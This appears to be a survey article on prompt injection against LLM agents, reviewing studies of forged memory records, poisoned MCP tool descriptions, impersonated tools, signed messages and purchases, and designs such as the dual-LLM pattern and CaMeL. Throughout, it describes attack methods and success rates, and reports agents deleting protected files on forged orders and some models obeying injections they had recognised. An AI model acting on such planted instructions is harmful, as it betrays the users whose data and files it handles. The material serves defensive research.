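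The result from one conversation held up in a larger test with 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. The researchers put tool tags around text that users had written, as happens when an injection arrives in a web page. The probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

The probe's measurements also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues placed the same hostile command in web pages with many different framings and made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. The success rate was 2% in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

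The command never changed, so its content can't explain the difference, but the framings might have worked in some other way, such as by making the command more prominent. A separate experiment gives better evidence that style affects behavior. When the researchers reworded a set of jailbreaks to remove the reasoning style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model cannot distinguish sounding like a role from being that role. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their data. Their probes could tell the tags apart when the words were identical, so the tags do affect the model's internal representations, and a model might hold more information about them in a form that a linear probe misses. Ordinary injections also succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model they tested as an agent except gpt-oss-20b (26%). Ye and colleagues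 attribute this resistance to memorized attack patterns, which is plausible, but they could not probe the closed models to check.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give more weight to a user's request than to the system instruction the request contradicts, which is a similar problem one level higher in the instruction hierarchy.

### A search for an abstract sense of source

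Leong also used probes, with results that at first seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues. In four open-weight models, the probes identified whether a text carried the markers of a system prompt, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory record with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance.

The model's activations therefore contain information about the labels. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it chooses an action. It also doesn't show that the model has any general notion of where a text came from, since a probe could score 100% just by detecting the marker.

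Leong ran a stricter experiment on two models to look for a general notion of source, with the analysis plan fixed beforehand. The texts attributed the same instructions either to the user or to a retrieved document, while role tags, position and quotation marks were held constant or balanced. The probes still distinguished the two sources with at least 95% accuracy, but they distinguished two ways of attributing an instruction to the *same* source just as well. A probe trained on first-person attributions did no better than about chance on third-person ones, and vice versa.

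The plan also included a check at the model's earliest layer, where the activations still mostly reflect the individual words. The test would halt if a probe did too well there, because the probe was probably relying on the wording. This happened with both models, so the experiment provides no evidence that they represent provenance abstractly, but it doesn't rule that out.

Leong then altered the activations of seven models along the direction that the probes associated with source. In 1,895 trials, this never changed whether the output mentioned the tool. But a refusal can also mention the tool, so this measure could have missed a change from obeying to refusing.

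### Three rates from the same trials

Leong's behavioral experiments used an agent with a tool for deleting files. Its memory contained a genuine record with an instruction to preserve a project directory and a forged record claiming authority for a cleanup. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong wrote 50 versions of the forged record and ran each version ten times on each of 29 models. Removing trials with technical errors left 14,294.

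How often did the models carry out the forged order? The answer is 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletions count.

| What the model did | Trials | Original rule | Wider rule | Any deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to delete the protected directory by name | 164 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Tried to delete a directory containing it, or named none | 1,659 | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
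| Tried to delete something else | 1,028 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Made no deletion call | 11,443 | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Average rate across the 29 models | | 1.21% | 12.9% | 20.2% |

None of the forged records named a directory, so the models had to choose one, and most of those that deleted anything chose the whole workspace. The original rule counted a deletion only if the call contained the project's path, so it missed attempts to delete the entire workspace, even though the project was inside it. GPT-4.1-mini never obeyed the forged record under that rule, but did so in 41.4% of trials under a wider rule that counted these attempts.

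The wider rule comes closest to measuring what the owner of the files would want to know, but Leong chose it after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated. The 95% confidence interval is 6.6% to 20.1%, and it applies only to these 29 models, which Leong selected because they were available. When the memory held no cleanup order, the rate under the wider rule was 0.08%. That comparison shows that the forged records caused the deletions, but it can't separate the effect of claiming authority from the effect of simply asking.

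*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a related problem in security tests of MCP. An evaluation's treatment labels can partly define the outcome it reports, even when the evaluation is fully reproducible.

The first version of Leong's paper gave 1.21% as its main result for varied prompts. The corrected version of October 20, 2026 reports all three rates and withdraws the suggestion that GPT-4.1-mini knew an order was fake and obeyed it anyway. In the original experiment, Leong told models to analyze the record before acting, and GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect the forgery in 98.7% of trials and to delete the files in 99.3%. However, the detection score came from a keyword search, which mostly matched sentences in which the model reported no sign of fabrication.

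Leong repeated the experiment and kept the full responses. GPT-4.1-mini again deleted the files in all 150 trials, but the two judge models never agreed that a response had called the record fake. In a further run with ten models, the judges found that the model had expressed doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions.

The correction also withdraws statements that Leong had notified the vendors and released the code and data. Without the data, outsiders can't check the counts.

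### How often models follow poisoned tool descriptions

Tool descriptions do not fit the hierarchy well. Guo and colleagues list tool definitions among the contents of the system message, which has the highest rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), which compares the message formats of several companies' interfaces, places the results of tool calls at the lowest rank. A hostile MCP server supplies both the definitions and the results, so its text can enter at either rank. Following the ranking perfectly could therefore lead a model to obey a poisoned description that its host program had put in the system prompt.

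In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow malicious instructions in a tool's description. They took the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and added a tool whose description contained instructions to misuse one of the legitimate tools. The added tool never had to run, as in the shadowing attack that Invariant Labs had disclosed. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the harmful call.

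Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. It ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The most successful attacks altered a detail of something the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient. Models rarely refused explicitly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in under 3% of cases.

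Wang and colleagues also took hostile instructions from a benchmark that places them in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. They suggest this is because a tool result is the latest text in the context window and because the moved instructions didn't specify when to act. If so, where a text appears does affect models, but in the wrong direction, since the instructions failed in the higher-ranking position. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not run the same instructions as tool results on the same models.

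Later measurements conflict on whether stronger models are safer. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) found that the five most capable models it tested acted on poisoned descriptions in over 89% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in close to 100%. Like Wang and colleagues, the paper attributes this to the models' skill at following instructions.

Newer models do not follow that pattern. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attacks on 18 models in July. They connected the models to tools through eleven agent frameworks and directly through OpenAI's interface. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

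| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Mistral's newer model did worse than its older one, so being new or large does not make a model resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think differences in safety training are the most likely explanation.

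The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for hostile instructions. One framework did better than most because it rejects tools with duplicate names. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

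In this study the agents could run their tools, and the researchers' own server recorded what reached it. The planted secret arrived in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. Many of the others could not have delivered it, because the test's fake tools recorded calls without sending anything. The 22.9% therefore measures what the models tried to do.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 10 of 527 cases. In four of them, it identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. So the behavior Leong claimed for GPT-4.1-mini does occur, but rarely.

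### What the refusals show

The low rates for recent Claude models add to other evidence that models do not ignore provenance. In Leong's trials with varied forged records, eight of the 29 models never tried to delete the protected directory, even by the wider rule. In a separate series with one fixed forged record, no Anthropic model obeyed the record in any of more than 2,400 trials.

Clear instructions also helped prevent deletion calls. Leong tested 15 models with new forged records and a system prompt that gave them read-only access and prohibited deletion. The models made a deletion call in only 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those trials, and twelve models made no deletion calls.

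That experiment changed both the forged records and the system prompt, so Leong varied them separately on five models, only two of which gave informative results. With the original forged record, prohibiting deletion in the system prompt lowered the attack's success rate on o4-mini from 96% to 40.5%. With the new records, the rate was zero under either system prompt. The prohibition more than halved the risk from the most effective attack, but changing the forged record's wording had a larger effect.

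Telling a model to examine the record before acting could be just as effective. In the repeated experiment, this instruction reduced GPT-5.5's deletions from 150 in 150 trials to none, and seven of the ten models made no deletions. It had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini. Such instructions also make models suspicious of harmless text as well as harmful text. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

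A refusal does not show that a model considered where the text came from, because the test itself sometimes prevents the model from acting. In one message layout, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of the forged orders, but it also carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorized.

Wording can also explain a refusal. Leong replaced the forged record with a casual request from a colleague that gave a reason and claimed no authority. All ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had never obeyed the forged record, deleted files in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Nothing in that setup forbade deletion, so complying was not disobedience. But the request came through the same memory channel as the forged record and was no easier to verify, though unlike the record it did not look like an attack.

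A claim of authority can still change what some models do. In one control experiment, the system prompt allowed only reading and the user asked for a deletion. When a memory record contained a claim that the agent's permissions had been raised, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. An equally long record that gave a practical reason for the deletion had no effect on any of the models. The hierarchy requires models to follow the system prompt over a stored note, but GPT-4.1-mini did the reverse.

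The most direct test would keep the words the same, change only the real label, and compare the model's actions. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies that moved instructions between roles and often found no change in the output. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training can increase the effect of a message's rank. Their model got better both at protecting a secret when a higher-ranking message required it and at revealing the same kind of information when that message allowed it, so it had not simply learned to refuse. But the system message normally comes first, and a model could learn to favor early text without using the tag. Ye and colleagues found signs of this, as their probes rated text as less system-like the later it appeared, and adding system tags made no difference.

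Provenance therefore has some effect on models. Labels change their activations, and training models to follow labels cut the success of persistent human attackers by about two thirds. But a model's response also depends on a text's wording and position, often more than on its label, and the author of a hostile text controls the wording. Poisoned tool descriptions are partly a different problem, because the host program may have given them a high-ranking label.

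The lowest rates also come mostly from attacks that the researchers fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and beat most of them over 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Leong responded to similar results by testing a monitor that enforces limits outside the model.

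## Experiments on what a digital signature adds

Hostile wording can change how a model treats a label, but it can't change the result of a signature check. Since 2025, researchers and companies have proposed signing tool definitions, messages between agents, and agents' purchases. In experiments from 2026, signatures stopped some attacks completely and had no effect on others.

### Signed tool definitions

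Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to MCP in which a tool's publisher signs its whole definition, including the name, description, argument format, version number and requested permissions. The host program then takes these steps before it shows the tool to the user or the model:

1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
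2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the user approved an earlier version, it asks again before accepting the new one.
4. If the version number is the same, it compares the definition's hash with the one it stored at approval, and asks again if they differ.
5. It stores the version, hash and permissions that the user approved.

These steps stop impersonation. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, an attacker copies the name and description of a document scanner and claims to be its maker, TrustedSoft. Users and models can't distinguish the copy from the original, but the attacker can't sign it with TrustedSoft's key. The steps also catch rug pulls. A pinned hash would do that too, but unlike a hash, a signature also helps when a host program encounters a tool for the first time or has to check whether an update came from the same publisher.

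A server might also offer an older version than the one the user approved, perhaps one with a known flaw. The older version's signature is still valid, and the proposal lets each host program allow that version, warn about it or block it.

Invariant Labs' hostile addition tool would pass a signature check, because its author could sign the description like any other publisher. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonation, so their claim to prevent it does not cover instructions hidden in a tool's description.

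The proposal is also weak against changes to the code behind a tool. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose publisher later makes it search the user's documents for financial files. They suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of its inputs and outputs. That would reveal a change to the interface, but the malicious version could leave it unchanged. The researchers released a working prototype but did not measure how well it stops attacks.

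*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Jamshidi and colleagues that signs more of what happens around a tool. The design checks the details of a tool call against a policy, signs them and records them in a log for auditors. The signed record covers the tool, its scope and its routing, but the designers do not claim that it matches what the user wanted.

### Two tools with the same name

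In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how often models choose an impostor's tool. They connected five models to a genuine MCP server, which had a tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and to an attacker's server with its own tool. They varied the attacker's tool name, its description, and whether it accepted the arguments the task needed. Under each condition, each model received ten wordings of the same request five times each, or 50 trials. Half the wordings emphasized the trusted destination or the intended provider.

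The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the attacker's tool.

| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, wrong arguments | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, wrong arguments | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, suitable arguments | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
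| Different name, description claiming official approval, suitable arguments | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

A matching name alone had almost no effect. When the attacker's tool also had a copied description and accepted suitable arguments, three models chose it every time. In 94% of those trials, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user what to do. Asking avoids a silent mistake, but the user may then have to choose between two tools that look the same.

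The 100% rates are surprising, since a model that cannot tell two tools apart should choose each about half the time. Something else in the setup, such as the order of the tools in the list, may have favored the attacker's tool. Anbiaee and colleagues do not report varying the order, so the exact rates may not carry over to other setups, but even a 50% rate would be a serious problem.

They suggest signed tool definitions as a remedy but did not test them. A signature could supply the missing fact of which publisher offers each tool. But the host program must act on it, for example by removing tools from all but the intended publisher before the model sees the list. If it only adds "verified publisher" to the tool's description, it creates another in-context label.

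A signature alone would also not rule out the tool in the last row of the table. An attacker could sign that tool under their own name, and its description would still claim official approval. To reject it, the host program would need to know which publisher the user meant.

### Requirements passed between agents

Chen and colleagues tested signatures on messages between agents. In their system, only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request. It writes a brief for two workers, who each propose values for some of the settings, and for a merger, which makes the final decision. The researchers compared four kinds of brief:

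- Free text.
- Structured data (JSON) with a separate entry for each requirement.
- An unsigned list in which each requirement has an exact quote from the request and a logical condition that code can check.
- The same kind of list with a signature.

With either kind of list, code checks the final decision against every condition. If the decision violates one, the merger can revise it once, and the system refuses to act if the revision still violates a condition. With a signed list, the system also refuses if the signature is invalid. Nothing checks decisions based on free text or structured data.

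A run was unsafe if the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 48 invented tasks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe runs.

| Form of the brief | No attack | Attacker changes a requirement in transit | Attacker adds a line to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
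| Structured data | 56.2% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6% | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |

Signing lowered the unsafe rate by 79.2 percentage points when an attacker changed a requirement in transit. Without a signature, the code checked the decision against the attacker's version of the requirement and usually found nothing wrong. Signing also lowered the unsafe rate from 50% to zero in gpt-oss-20b and from 91.7% to zero in gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from how signatures work, since an altered list can't match the old signature. The experiment therefore measures how much harm the unsigned lists allow.

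(The original runs used a tag made with a single secret key, which the same code both created and checked. When the researchers later replayed 832 stored lists with public-key signatures, the verdicts were identical.)

Signing blocked the altered requirements by halting the work. In the tampered runs with Qwen3-8B, the system refused to act 97.9% of the time and never reached a correct decision. An attacker who can alter the messages can therefore still prevent the agents from finishing their work.

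When there was no attack, the improvement came from the checks, since the signed and unsigned lists had the same unsafe rate. The checks mainly turned bad decisions into refusals. The system completed 43.8% of the tasks correctly with signed lists, the same share as with structured data.

Better models gained less. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b were unsafe more often with signed lists than with structured data: 11.1% of runs versus 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and 16.7% versus 8.3% for gemma-4-12b. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test whether they could be due to chance. They attribute gpt-oss-20b's difference to the code enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. That model also failed to produce a usable list for 8 of its 36 tasks.

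### How a false requirement gets a valid signature

One of the tasks is an IT request with three settings, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on): an administrator grant *a*, a security review *s*, and VPN access for a vendor *v*. The user states two requirements:

a = 1 ⇒ s = 1

s = 1 ⇒ v = 0

The user would also like a = 1, v = 1 and s = 0 where the requirements allow. Suppose the agents treat the administrator grant as the most important preference. They set a = 1, so the first requirement forces s = 1. The second then forces v = 0, which means the vendor gets no VPN access.

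Now suppose that an attacker can add a line to the request before the orchestrator reads it. The line restates the rule about VPN access as advice only. If the orchestrator believes it, the list may look like this:

| Source of the quote | Condition for the code to check |
|---|---|
| The user's sentence about the administrator grant | a = 1 ⇒ s = 1 |
| The attacker's line about VPN access | None (every decision passes) |

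Before signing, the code checks that each quote appears in the request. Both quotes do, because the attacker's line is now part of the request. The code then signs the list, and every agent that receives it correctly finds the signature valid, because nobody has changed the list since it was signed.

The merger can now satisfy one more preference by setting v = 1, so it chooses a = 1, s = 1, v = 1. The code checks this decision against the signed list and finds no violation. The system then gives the vendor the access the user had ruled out.

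Chen and colleagues tested this kind of attack with three fixed lines, which withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. They also designed checks to run before signing. The table shows the results for signed lists.

| Model | Unsafe runs, no attack | Unsafe runs, hostile line | Unsafe runs, hostile line and new checks | Harmless requests the new checks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
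| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

The hostile line led to 76 unsafe runs across the three models when the new checks were off. In all 76, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one, and no run was unsafe under any of the other attacks.

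### Checks before signing

The researchers wrote eight rules for the step before signing and tested six of them in code:

- Each item must have a source in the request.
- That source must be in text the user wrote.
- An item counts as mandatory only if its source contains a word such as "must".
- Every mandatory sentence in the request must have a valid item.
- An exception must stay attached to the requirement it modifies.
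- If any check fails, the system must refuse to sign.

The untested rules would ask the user to confirm requirements with serious consequences, and would store enough information for others to repeat the checks.

In the VPN example, the completeness rule catches the attack because the user's original sentence still contains "must" and no valid item covers it. The checks blocked 76 unsafe runs, all of which violated this rule. Giving the checks information about which text came from the user did not change any decision.

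Refusing harmless requests reduced correct completions by less than the table suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the checks refused 22 of 48 harmless requests, but only 4 of those 22 would have ended correctly without the checks. Another 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision, and 11 would have produced no decision. The share of harmless tasks that the system completed correctly fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. It fell from 63.9% to 61.1% for gpt-oss-20b and stayed at 77.8% for gemma-4-12b.

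The perfect blocking rate is a best case, because the researchers took some of the words that the checks look for from the attack lines. An attacker who knew the checks could look for a way around them. For example, if an attack line led the orchestrator to quote the user's genuine sentence about VPN access but attach the condition s = 1 ⇒ v = 1, the checks would pass, because they confirm that the quote is genuine but don't fully test whether the condition matches its meaning.

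All three main models are small. In a brief trial with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, the hostile line similarly raised unsafe runs from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12. The researchers did not test the strongest models, which may be harder to fool.

### A signed tool that leaks data

A malicious publisher can hide an attack in a tool's code, where it works even if the model makes no mistakes. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a tool that extracts text from documents using an outside text-recognition service. The company using the tool lets this service receive finance documents but not personnel records.

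The tool first processes a salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy in memory. Later, when it processes an invoice, it adds the salary sheet to the request it sends to the service. The publisher's signature is valid because it covers the hidden code along with the rest of the program, and the service is a permitted destination.

The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a guard from Meta that restricts which files and network addresses a tool can use. In its stronger configurations, the guard blocked another tool's attempt to send data directly to an unlisted address. But the hidden salary sheet reached the permitted service in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. Three trials are few, but ordinary code usually behaves more consistently than a model. Aun and colleagues say the guard worked as designed, because it controls where a tool sends data, not which items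 it sends.

Restarting the tool before each call would erase the copy in memory. But restarting would not help if the agent gave the tool the invoice and the salary sheet in the same call, since the hidden code could then send both to the service.

Aun and colleagues' remedy is to let the code run but limit what it receives. Each document x has a set of labels ℓ(x), such as {finance}, and each destination d has a set of labels c(d) that it may receive. The documents d may see are

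V(d) = {x : ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)}.

For the text-recognition service, V(d) contains the invoice but not the salary sheet. When a call involves both documents, the system works as follows:

1. It keeps a clean process in which the tool has started but has never received user data.
2. It groups the call's destinations by the documents they may see. Here, the service may see the invoice, and the agent may see both documents.
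3. It makes a copy of the clean process for each group and gives each copy only that group's documents.
4. A separate program, the broker, sends requests to the service only from the copy that holds just the invoice. It never delivers the other copy's requests to the service.
5. It destroys each copy once that copy has finished.

A tool that needs to remember something between calls must store it through the broker, which keeps data with different clearances apart.

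Aun and colleagues prove that this design satisfies a version of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference property. If the salary sheet changes but everything the service is allowed to see stays the same, the service receives the same requests. The proof covers any signed tool, even a malicious one, so the guarantee holds without anyone having to find the hidden code.

They also made 153 test runs under each of six protections, using malicious tools they had written themselves.

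| Protection | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned key | 114 |
| Also labels on the tool's replies, as in the research systems CaMeL and FIDES | 108 |
| Also limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| Also a fresh process for every call | 15 |
| One clean copy for every call, holding all of the call's data | 9 |
| Separate copies for destinations that may see different data | 0 |

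A language model then generated 91 more malicious variants. A list of permitted destinations stopped the 71 that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. The new design leaked nothing in any of these tests.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. Four existing MCP servers returned the same results as before in 780 calls, except for the time shown by a clock tool. An agent using the system completed all seven test tasks.

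The proof assumes that the company labels its documents correctly, the clean process contains no user data, the copies cannot communicate with each other, and the operating system and broker work correctly. It treats the tool's name, its arguments and the document names as public, so a secret in an argument would have no protection. It also ignores information that a tool could convey through the timing of its requests.

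The design does not stop a tool from sending a harmful command to a permitted destination or an agent from following a planted instruction. However, another program can use the design's labels to help determine where the agent may send a result.

In this design, the signature can help establish who is responsible for code that leaks data, although it doesn't prevent the leak. If two copies send different requests to the same destination, the broker records the difference. A third party can then rerun the exact signed release to test whether forbidden data caused the difference. If the test confirms this, the signature links the code to its publisher.

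### Signed purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorizations, called mandates, to approve purchases by shopping agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes version 0.2, which Google released in April. One mandate authorizes the checkout and another authorizes the payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so an attacker can't use approval for one cart to pay for another. If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key.

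Merchants can influence the agent before anyone signs. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) put three kinds of hostile text in product descriptions. Text telling the agent to look up another customer's payment methods succeeded in 90% of trials, and text telling it to alter the cart succeeded in 56%. A false claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, led the agent to recommend a more expensive one in 73.3%.

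Like the false note about the salary list, this claim contains no instruction. The final cart matches the product listing exactly, so nothing in the signed records looks wrong. The 73.3% measures recommendations, not completed purchases, so a user who is present could still refuse the more expensive product.

The researchers measured these rates on small, inexpensive models, after refining their wording against an unprotected agent. The 90% and 56% are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in AP2's sample agents, and the 73.3% is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The false claim worked on the older model only 23.3% of the time. It worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models the researchers tested, but only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company. Models can apparently resist this attack, but a merchant or bank usually can't choose which model a customer's agent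 uses.

AP2's designers expected agents to be misled. In their security document, they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on constraints in the mandates, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted payees. These constraints are action checks, but Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent does set them, but they cannot cover the lookup of payment methods, which happens before any mandate exists.

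Louck and colleagues propose a separate defense for each attack. The agent looks up payment methods with a token tied to the user's session, so it can't look up another customer's. Code compares the signed cart with a record of what the shop displayed, and rejects added items, changed prices and totals that don't add up. In their tests, these two measures blocked the corresponding attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

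The system's only defense against the false claim is to ask the user before it buys the more expensive of two matching products. If the user has set a budget, the system doesn't ask, so a dishonest merchant could still steer the agent to the more expensive product within that budget.

Aviv and colleagues cataloged 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment existed. They assumed that attackers cannot forge signatures, so stronger cryptography would not remove these threats.

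### Where the trusted step moves

A valid signature ties exact content to the holder of a key, so an attacker has to act before the content is signed or exploit something it already permits. The table shows which step then needs protection.

| Signed content | Attack the signature stops | Step that still needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Impersonating the publisher | Reviewing the description and choosing which publishers to accept |
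| Tool's code | Altering a release after the publisher signs it | Deciding what data the code receives |
| List of requirements | Changing a requirement in transit | Extracting the requirements from the request |
| Cart and payment | Using an approval for another purchase | Choosing the products and showing the user what they are approving |

A signature is most useful when content passes through systems that could alter it. Signing made little or no difference when nobody tampered with Chen and colleagues' lists, and it adds little if a list never leaves one trusted host program.

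How hard it is to protect the earlier step depends on what produces the signed content. Code can compare a cart with a product listing because both contain exact names and prices, but it is much harder for code to confirm that a list of requirements matches a request in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the user, who knows what the request meant, to confirm the list before it is signed. But users may spot a wrong requirement more easily than a missing one, and two of the researchers' three hostile lines were meant to remove a requirement.

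## Evaluations of designs that separate reading from acting

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the orchestrator wrote false requirements because it had read the attacker's line first. Other designs keep outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Alice's assistant must still learn from her meeting notes what Bob asked for, so a second model that cannot act reads them.

### Two models and named variables

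Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic arrangement. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time. The host program passes material between them and stores each piece of outside text in a variable. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

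1. The planning model requests the latest email.
2. The host program fetches it, stores the text as $VAR1, and gives the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The host program puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The planning model tells the host program to display $VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

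If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to the rule about names, in which the host program may show the planning model an answer from the quarantined model if code can confirm that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes outside text to the planning model undoes the protection. The pattern also treats the user's words as safe, which they aren't if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. An attacker could even hijack a summary to ask the user to copy encoded data into the attacker's website.

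Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in the pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, quotes their example, which is nearly the same as Alice's request. The user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says the notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model correctly plans to read the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address from text that an attacker may have edited. If it returns the attacker's address, the host program sends the document there, and the change never reaches the planning model.

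### Alice's request in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs it. Suppose that Alice's notes list the participants' addresses. Her request could become this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```
notes   = read_notes(last_event_with("Bob"))
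title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = find_file(title)
send_file(file, address)
```

Alice's assistant had to read something before it could choose the file and the address, but the planning model can decide the steps in advance and leave those two values blank.

The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. One records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they describe data and are not credentials like capability tokens. When the program computes a value y from x₁, …, xₙ, the labels combine:

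sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

A value's sources include everything that contributed to it, and only people who may read all of its inputs may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read the notes, but only Alice and Bob may read the launch plan that Bob requested. The program found the launch plan using a title from the notes, so the labels combine to give {Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob} = {Alice, Bob}. A suitable policy allows `send_file` only if the address belongs to someone in that set. The table shows what happens if Carol edits the notes.

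| Content of the notes | Transfer the program attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's real request and address | Launch plan to Bob | Sent |
| An added instruction to send the salary list to an outsider as well | Launch plan to Bob | Sent, with no second transfer, because the program has no step for one |
| An outsider's address in place of Bob's | Launch plan to the outsider | Refused, or held for Alice's approval |
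| A false statement that Bob requested the salary list, which only Alice and the payroll staff may read | Salary list to Bob | Refused, or held for Alice's approval |
| A false statement that Bob requested last year's launch plan, which he may read | Last year's plan to Bob | Sent |

Unlike a signature check, this policy can give different results for the clean notes and the hostile ones, because it depends on where the data would go. It also catches the false statement about the salary list. In the last row, Carol changes what the assistant does, but only within what Alice already permits.

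### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text may determine which existing branch runs, but it cannot add a branch. Second, the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call. With no policies, only the first part of the guarantee remains.

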